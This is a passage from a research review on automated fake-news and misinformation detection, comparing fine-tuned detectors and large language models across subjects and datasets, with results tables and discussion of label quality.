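They then repeated the comparison with six datasets and varied the number of training items.

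| Dataset | DeBERTa, 100 per class | MERMAID, 100 per class | DeBERTa, 200 per class | MERMAID, 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 84% | 47% | 84% | 68% |
| Islamic issues | 98% | 52% | 98% | 82% |
| War in Syria | 48% | 48% | 40% | 51% |
| COVID-19 posts | 88% | 84% | 91% | 82% |
| ISOT | 99% | 92% | 99% | 85% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 57% | 56% | 60% | 57% |

Doubling the data greatly improved MERMAID's performance on two datasets but worsened it on ISOT and the COVID-19 posts. MERMAID may need data that is more consistent as well as more plentiful.

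Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute the poor results with little data to routing collapse, in which the gate sends nearly every item to the same expert. This can happen because the gate and the experts learn at the same time. If one expert does slightly better early on, the gate sends it more items, it improves faster than the others, and the gate then sends it even more. The remaining experts hardly learn anything, so the detector in effect relies on one network despite having the complexity of several.

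They measured the collapse in two ways. Gate entropy is low when the gate gives nearly all the weight for an item to a single expert. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the experts' total weights divided by their mean, is high when some experts get far more weight than others. With ten experts, it would be 0 if all got equal weight and 3 if one got all of it. In the test with all ten datasets, the coefficient was between 1.6 and 3.0 on the individual datasets, and entropy was mostly close to zero.

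A high coefficient on a single dataset could mean that routing has collapsed, but it could also mean that the gate correctly sent, for example, all celebrity articles to a celebrity expert. The mixed test set is more informative because it has equal numbers of items from every dataset. The coefficient there was 2.4, which is equivalent to using only one or two of the ten experts. This supports the view that routing collapsed, provided the researchers calculated the coefficient with items from different datasets mixed together.

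### How many labelled examples are enough?

On the three largest datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used, a fine-tuned DeBERTa recovered about four fifths of its lost accuracy with 200 labelled items from the target dataset.

| Target dataset | No target items | 200 target items | Trained on the target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 posts | 60% | 89% | 97% |
| ISOT | 83% | 98% | 100% |
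| LIAR-PLUS | 45% | 58% | 63% |

Training for the middle column also used 1,800 items from the other nine datasets, far fewer than the tens of thousands used for the first column. The smaller datasets are less useful for this comparison because 200 items can be their entire normal training set.

DACA's results suggest a similar answer. On the same COVID-19 articles, the best detector in DITFEND's tests had a macro F1 of 0.96 after training on a full labelled set. If 0.96 is the highest score a detector can reach, 50 labels closed about half of DACA's gap to it, 100 closed two thirds and 150 closed three quarters. These fractions are rough because the two papers used different detectors and test sets.

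Some of this quick recovery may come from learning the target dataset's shortcuts. Some words in MM-COVID, such as "clinic", give away the label, and a detector can learn such clues from a few examples. It could then score well on the rest of MM-COVID without being much better at judging other COVID-19 news.

Collecting even 150 reliable labels can be slow, and would take Medizin Transparent more than a year. Mao and colleagues also point out that early in an outbreak, even experts may not know which claims are true. Methods that work without labels are most useful then, but their scores of roughly 0.65 to 0.78 on new subjects are too low for a detector to act without human review.

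### No tests on environmental news

None of the methods described here has been tested on environmental news. Weibo21 has no environmental category, although some of its science and disaster posts may touch on the subject. The English tests of DITFEND, DACA and DAUD covered politics, entertainment and COVID-19, and none of the ten datasets in the MERMAID comparison is about the environment.

A researcher could run a small first test on Climate-FEVER, using 150 of its 908 claims labelled as supported or refuted for adaptation and the other 758 for testing. But these claims are single sentences, so they would differ in length as well as subject from the political or celebrity articles used to train a detector. Training on short political statements from LIAR instead would reduce the difference in length, though the two datasets would still have different criteria for labelling a claim false.

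## Language models as detectors and as writers of training data

A large language model can rate a climate claim without training on any labelled climate claims. If its ratings are accurate enough, the shortage of celebrity and environmental corpora matters much less, because researchers would need labelled data only to test the model. Language models can also write false articles on request, which might fill gaps in the training data. There is fairly good evidence that they work as detectors, at least when they can search the web, but much weaker evidence that their invented articles make good training data.

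### Asking a model for a verdict

A researcher can prompt a model with no examples (zero-shot) or with a few labelled ones (few-shot), and can also let it search the web. The examples show how a particular corpus uses its labels, without changing the model. To check whether rinsing your nose with salt water cures the flu, a model with web search might write the query "saline nasal rinse influenza trial", read some of the pages it finds, and search again if necessary before answering.

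Even with zero-shot prompting, a language model can beat a detector trained on other subjects. Qwen3-32B did so on seven of the ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested.

### GPT-4 on the older datasets

Thibault and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 24 claim datasets, with and without web search, and gave it no examples in the prompt. Newer models have surpassed it, so its scores are mainly useful as a historical reference. The table shows its F1 scores on eight of the datasets.

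| Dataset | Subject | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | Environment | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| CoAID | Health | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| PubHealthTab | Health | 49.3% | 30.8% |
| Check-COVID | Health | 85.4% | 78.8% |
| MM-COVID | Health | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| LIAR | Politics | 50.7% | 44.8% |
| LIAR-New | Politics | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Politics | 81.0% | 81.9% |

A dataset's subject is a poor predictor of how well GPT-4 did on it. GPT-4's scores on the health datasets range from 31% to 87%, and its score on Climate-FEVER falls in the middle of that range. How researchers obtained each dataset's claims and labels probably matters more.

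Search raised the score on 14 of the 24 datasets and lowered it on the other ten, and the average fell by about half a point. Some of the drops may be due to old claims without dates. A search for a LIAR statement about unemployment in 2010, for example, could easily return current figures. Search helped on LIAR-New, whose statements are about a decade newer. Old, undated claims would not explain the large drop on PubHealthTab, where search may have made the model more cautious or found evidence that conflicts with the label.

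### Sound answers that count as errors

Some of GPT-4's low scores reflect problems with the labels. Two experts judged whether the reasoning was valid in samples of the explanations GPT-4 gave when it could search.

| Dataset | Answers that contradicted the label | Valid | Invalid | Answers that matched the label | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | 100 | 55 | 30 | 100 | 76 | 1 |
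| FEVER | 100 | 38 | 34 | Not checked | | |
| MM-COVID | 70 | 39 | 3 | 100 | 89 | 0 |

GPT-4's reasoning was valid in more than half of its apparent errors on LIAR-New. One statement was labeled "false" because it came with a fake video, but the statement itself was true and didn't mention the video. GPT-4's objection to the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place" was that Vietnam is not just a place but a country.

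This can change a score a lot. Suppose a model matches the label on 700 of 1,000 LIAR-New claims. If 55% of the other 300 answers are also defensible, as many as 865 of its answers are reasonable, although its accuracy is 70%. A fine-tuned detector gains less from counting defensible answers as correct, because it has learned the dataset's labelling patterns, including the odd ones. Comparing the two by accuracy alone therefore puts the language model at a disadvantage.

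However, a verdict can be validly reasoned and still not help a moderator, who would want to know that the post with the fake video was misleading. The experts' judgements are also uncertain, since they agreed on only 60% of the explanations before discussing their differences.

Thibault and colleagues tried to automate this check. They gave a later version of GPT-4 both the explanation and the professional fact-check, and asked it to score the contradiction between them from 0 to 10. When they counted scores of 3 or less as valid, the results matched the experts' judgments 68% of the time on LIAR-New. They chose that cut-off because it worked best on the same data. Accepting every explanation would have matched the experts almost as often, since they found 131 of the 200 valid. Thibault and colleagues don't recommend the automated check as a main measure.

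### What web search adds

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* compares 15 models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information". Without search, the standard models had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Answers of "not enough information" can't match any rating, so they may account for some of these low scores. Models designed to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average.

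Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers cited PolitiFact's own article on the claim, and in those cases it may have simply found the published verdict. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

The researchers also built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, a program gave the model the three, six or nine most similar summaries, and GPT-4o's macro F1 reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three for 96% of claims. The score therefore mostly measures whether a model can recognise the relevant summary and copy the rating, rather than how well it can judge claims that nobody has checked.

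Newer claims give a better test. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) draws on Community Notes from 2025, which are corrections that X users write and that appear publicly once people with different views rate them helpful. It used GPT-5.5 to turn each post and its note into separate claims, labelled false if the note refuted them and true if the note supported them. The dataset contains 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages. The table gives macro F1 on the 3,578 most recent.

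| Model | Claim only | With extended reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38% | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 67% | 78% |
| Grok 4.3 | 54% | 72% | 84% |

Grok 4.3's 84% is probably close to the highest score possible with these labels. In an audit, the labels matched independent judgements of the facts 90.3% of the time, so a perfect fact-checker would score only about 90%. Subject made little difference once Grok could search. Its scores for politics and finance differed by less than six points in every language, and neither subject was consistently harder.

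The models searched in 2026 for claims from 2025, so they could have found later news coverage or the notes themselves. The dataset doesn't cover health, celebrities or the environment, and journalists report heavily on both of its subjects. A study with the same design but claims about pesticides or wildfires might find a larger gap between subjects.

### Borrowing labelled examples from other subjects

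Few-shot prompting needs some labelled texts, and for a new subject these have to come from other subjects. RAEmoLLM and RAAR retrieve labelled texts that resemble the one being classified. Neither method looks up facts about the claim.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RAEmoLLM*, choose examples by emotional tone.

1. EmoLLaMA, a language model trained to rate emotion, converts each text into a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects its tone.
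2. For a new text, a program finds the four labelled texts on other subjects whose lists are most similar.
3. A second language model receives the new text and the four examples with their labels, and gives a verdict.

The idea is that false stories have a distinctive emotional tone. In FakeNewsAMT and Celebrity combined, fake articles scored slightly higher than real ones for anger and fear and slightly lower for joy. Average anger, for instance, was 0.41 for fake articles and 0.36 for real ones.

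The table compares F1 scores on those articles and on PHEME, a set of tweets about nine breaking news events. The examples for each test came from the other subjects or events in the same collection.

| Model | Articles, no examples | Articles, random examples | Articles, retrieved examples | PHEME, no examples | PHEME, random examples | PHEME, retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
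| Mistral-7b | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Retrieval helped the small models most. GPT-4o gained almost nothing on the articles, perhaps because its training data included them, as Liu and colleagues suspect. It gained eight points on PHEME, where the labels are "rumour" and "non-rumour" instead of "fake" and "real". The examples may have helped mainly by showing how the dataset's builders separated rumours from non-rumours, which a model can't easily infer. The best fine-tuned detector still scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on PHEME, at 0.73, but the best one on the articles reached only 0.70.

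*RAAR* (January 2026) goes further and trains a model to reason about the examples. For each text, RAAR retrieves two examples similar in meaning, two in sentiment and two in writing style. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 each analyse the text from one of these angles, and a fourth combines their analyses into a verdict. If the verdict doesn't match the label, the copies revise their reasoning for up to three rounds. If the verdict is still wrong, they receive hints that lead them to the right answer. The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the resulting explanations and rewarded them for correct verdicts.

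The model therefore wrote some of these explanations to fit a label it already had. Training on them may teach the smaller model to justify a verdict more than to judge what is true.

The next table gives macro F1 on three datasets. COCO contains tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, labelled as promoting a theory, only mentioning one, or being unrelated.

| Model | FakeNewsAMT and Celebrity | PHEME | COCO | Average |
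|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1, retrieved examples | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B, no examples | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B, retrieved examples | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| RAAR-14b, trained from Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

RAAR-14b has the best average, but most of its lead over GPT-4.1 without examples comes from COCO, which has the most specialised labels. With examples, GPT-4.1 nearly matched it on COCO. On the news articles, where the question is simply whether a story is true, GPT-4.1 did best with no examples. So labelled data from other subjects seems to help large models learn unusual labels more than it helps them recognise falsehood.

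The test articles were probably the 500 in Celebrity, since every accuracy in that results column is a multiple of 0.2%. If so, FakeNewsAMT supplied the examples, and the scores are much better than those of older detectors trained on FakeNewsAMT and tested on Celebrity. RAAR-14b still tended to flag sensational celebrity stories as fake and to accept false ones written in a conventional news style. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 also flagged genuine gossip too often in Lai's test. RAAR's three angles all concern the text's wording and content, so the method cannot detect that a dull story is false.

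### Worse on public health than on technology

Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested models on eight subjects using MANYFAKE, a set of 6,798 fake articles written by language models. Each article starts from a subject, a claim rated by the fact-checking site Snopes, or a genuine news article. The table shows the share of fakes that three models caught without web search, for articles that another model had revised one to three times.

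| How the article became false | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from a subject alone | 10% | 67% | 92% |
| Built around a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
| Small changes to a true claim | 2% | 52% | 66% |
| True claim in the wrong context | 2% | 47% | 66% |
| True claim with an invented context | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| Imitation of a real article | 12% | 64% | 75% |

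GPT-4o was 88% accurate on the older articles in FakeNewsAMT and Celebrity, but it missed nearly all the articles that mixed truth with falsehood. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did far better but still missed between a fifth and a half of the mixed articles.

Both newer models caught significantly fewer fakes about COVID-19 and public health than about AI and technology. GPT-5.1 was also relatively weak on local news, and Gemini 3 Flash on politics. The fakes in each subject were made with the same mix of methods, so the mix doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data has more about technology than about public health, but they didn't test this.

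MANYFAKE contains no real articles, so a program that labeled everything fake would score 100%. Another possible explanation is that a model is more likely to label any story about AI fake, which would catch more fakes on that subject but also raise more false alarms. Telling the explanations apart would require genuine articles on the same eight subjects. Repeating the test with web search would also be useful, because careful reading alone can't reveal that someone has changed an infection rate to another plausible figure.

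### Turning true reports into false ones

COVID-Fact generated false claims by replacing single words in true ones. Newer projects give a language model a true report and prompt it to rewrite the whole report with a specified kind of error, so each false text comes with a label for how it is false.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Satapara, Mehta and colleagues (2024) made the FakeSumm dataset this way from articles by the Indian news channel CNN-News18. One article reported that 13 people, including five children, had gone to health facilities in Gandhinagar because of a suspected cholera outbreak, and that two cases had been confirmed. GPT-4 wrote several misleading summaries of the article.

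- An invented story blamed a genetically modified strain that had escaped from a laboratory.
- A wrong attribution had the World Health Organization confirming the outbreak.
- Wrong quantities turned the 13 people into thousands and the two confirmed cases into more than 100.
- Slanted versions praised the authorities' quick response or blamed them for failing to prevent the outbreak.

The team fine-tuned BERT to identify correct summaries and the four kinds of false ones. One version received only the summary, and the other also received the news article that a search program ranked as the best match.

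| Kind of summary | Number in test set | F1, summary only | F1, with article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,184 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Slanted | 64 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Invented story | 49 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Wrong attribution | 60 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Wrong quantities | 34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

BERT did best on slanted summaries, which have a recognisable tone. It identified only about five of the 34 summaries with wrong quantities. Giving it the article hardly helped, even though the article usually contained the right numbers.

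The dataset may also let a detector separate correct summaries from false ones by recognising which model wrote them. GPT-3.5 wrote the correct summaries, partly because GPT-4 cost about 15 times as much, and GPT-4 wrote the false ones. The reported precision and recall imply that BERT labelled roughly 130 of the 207 false summaries as false without seeing the article, though it often chose the wrong kind of falsehood. Tone explains some of that, but BERT may also have learned to tell the two models' writing apart. Using one model for both the correct and the false summaries would have removed this clue.

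The labels on generated articles can also be wrong. When two researchers checked 480 articles while MANYFAKE was being built, they found 17 in which the model had corrected the falsehood it was supposed to spread. Another 18 made claims that the researchers could neither confirm nor refute. Wang and colleagues filtered out the corrected articles, along with refusals and articles with a disclaimer that they were fictional. Without this filtering, a detector trained on the data would learn to label some accurate articles as fake.

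Language models can at least generate data on subjects that lack it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated false articles on six subjects, including health, politics and the environment, to measure how hard they would be to check. Checking the articles with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing them.

A detector trained on generated falsehoods may not recognise those that people write. Satapara and colleagues tested BERT only on their own generated summaries, and Wang and colleagues used MANYFAKE to test existing models, not to train new ones. Models trained on other invented data have transferred poorly, both from FEVER's made-up claims to real climate claims and from FakeNewsAMT's fakes to celebrity magazines. A news report altered by a language model is also quite different from a WhatsApp rumour, which may never have had a true version.

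### Is subject-specific training data still needed?

The case against training a dedicated detector is strongest for small corpora. Celebrity has only 500 articles, and a DeBERTa trained on it was about 82% accurate, while GPT-4.1 reached 86% without training on what were probably the same articles. There is little training data for climate articles, so a general model with search may be the only practical choice. A zero-shot model also can't learn a corpus's shortcuts by training on it. It can be used from the first day of an epidemic, although a search may find little reliable evidence that early.

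Defenders of labelled data can point out that language models' best scores on old articles may reflect memory. He and colleagues found that even newly checked claims often concern facts a model already knows. Some fine-tuned detectors also still outperform large language models. DeBERTa beat Qwen3-32B on the COVID-19 posts with only 200 of them in its training data, though part of its lead may come from shortcuts. Models that search the web also depend on human fact-checkers, whose pages GPT-4o cited most often for political claims.

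On balance, it is no longer worth training a detector on a small corpus just to classify claims as true or false. Training a model or giving it examples is still worthwhile when the labels have project-specific definitions, such as "rumour" in PHEME or the types of argument in CARDS, because a general model can't apply those definitions unless someone supplies them.

Testing still requires labelled examples from each subject, because a model's score on one subject doesn't reliably predict its score on another. The gap between public health and technology was visible only because the articles were labelled by subject. The test set can be fairly small, though. If a model is right about 80% of 400 randomly chosen claims, the margin of error is about four points, which is usually enough to reveal a ten-point gap between two subjects. Thibault and colleagues also recommend reading at least 25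 correct and 25 incorrect answers to catch faulty labels.
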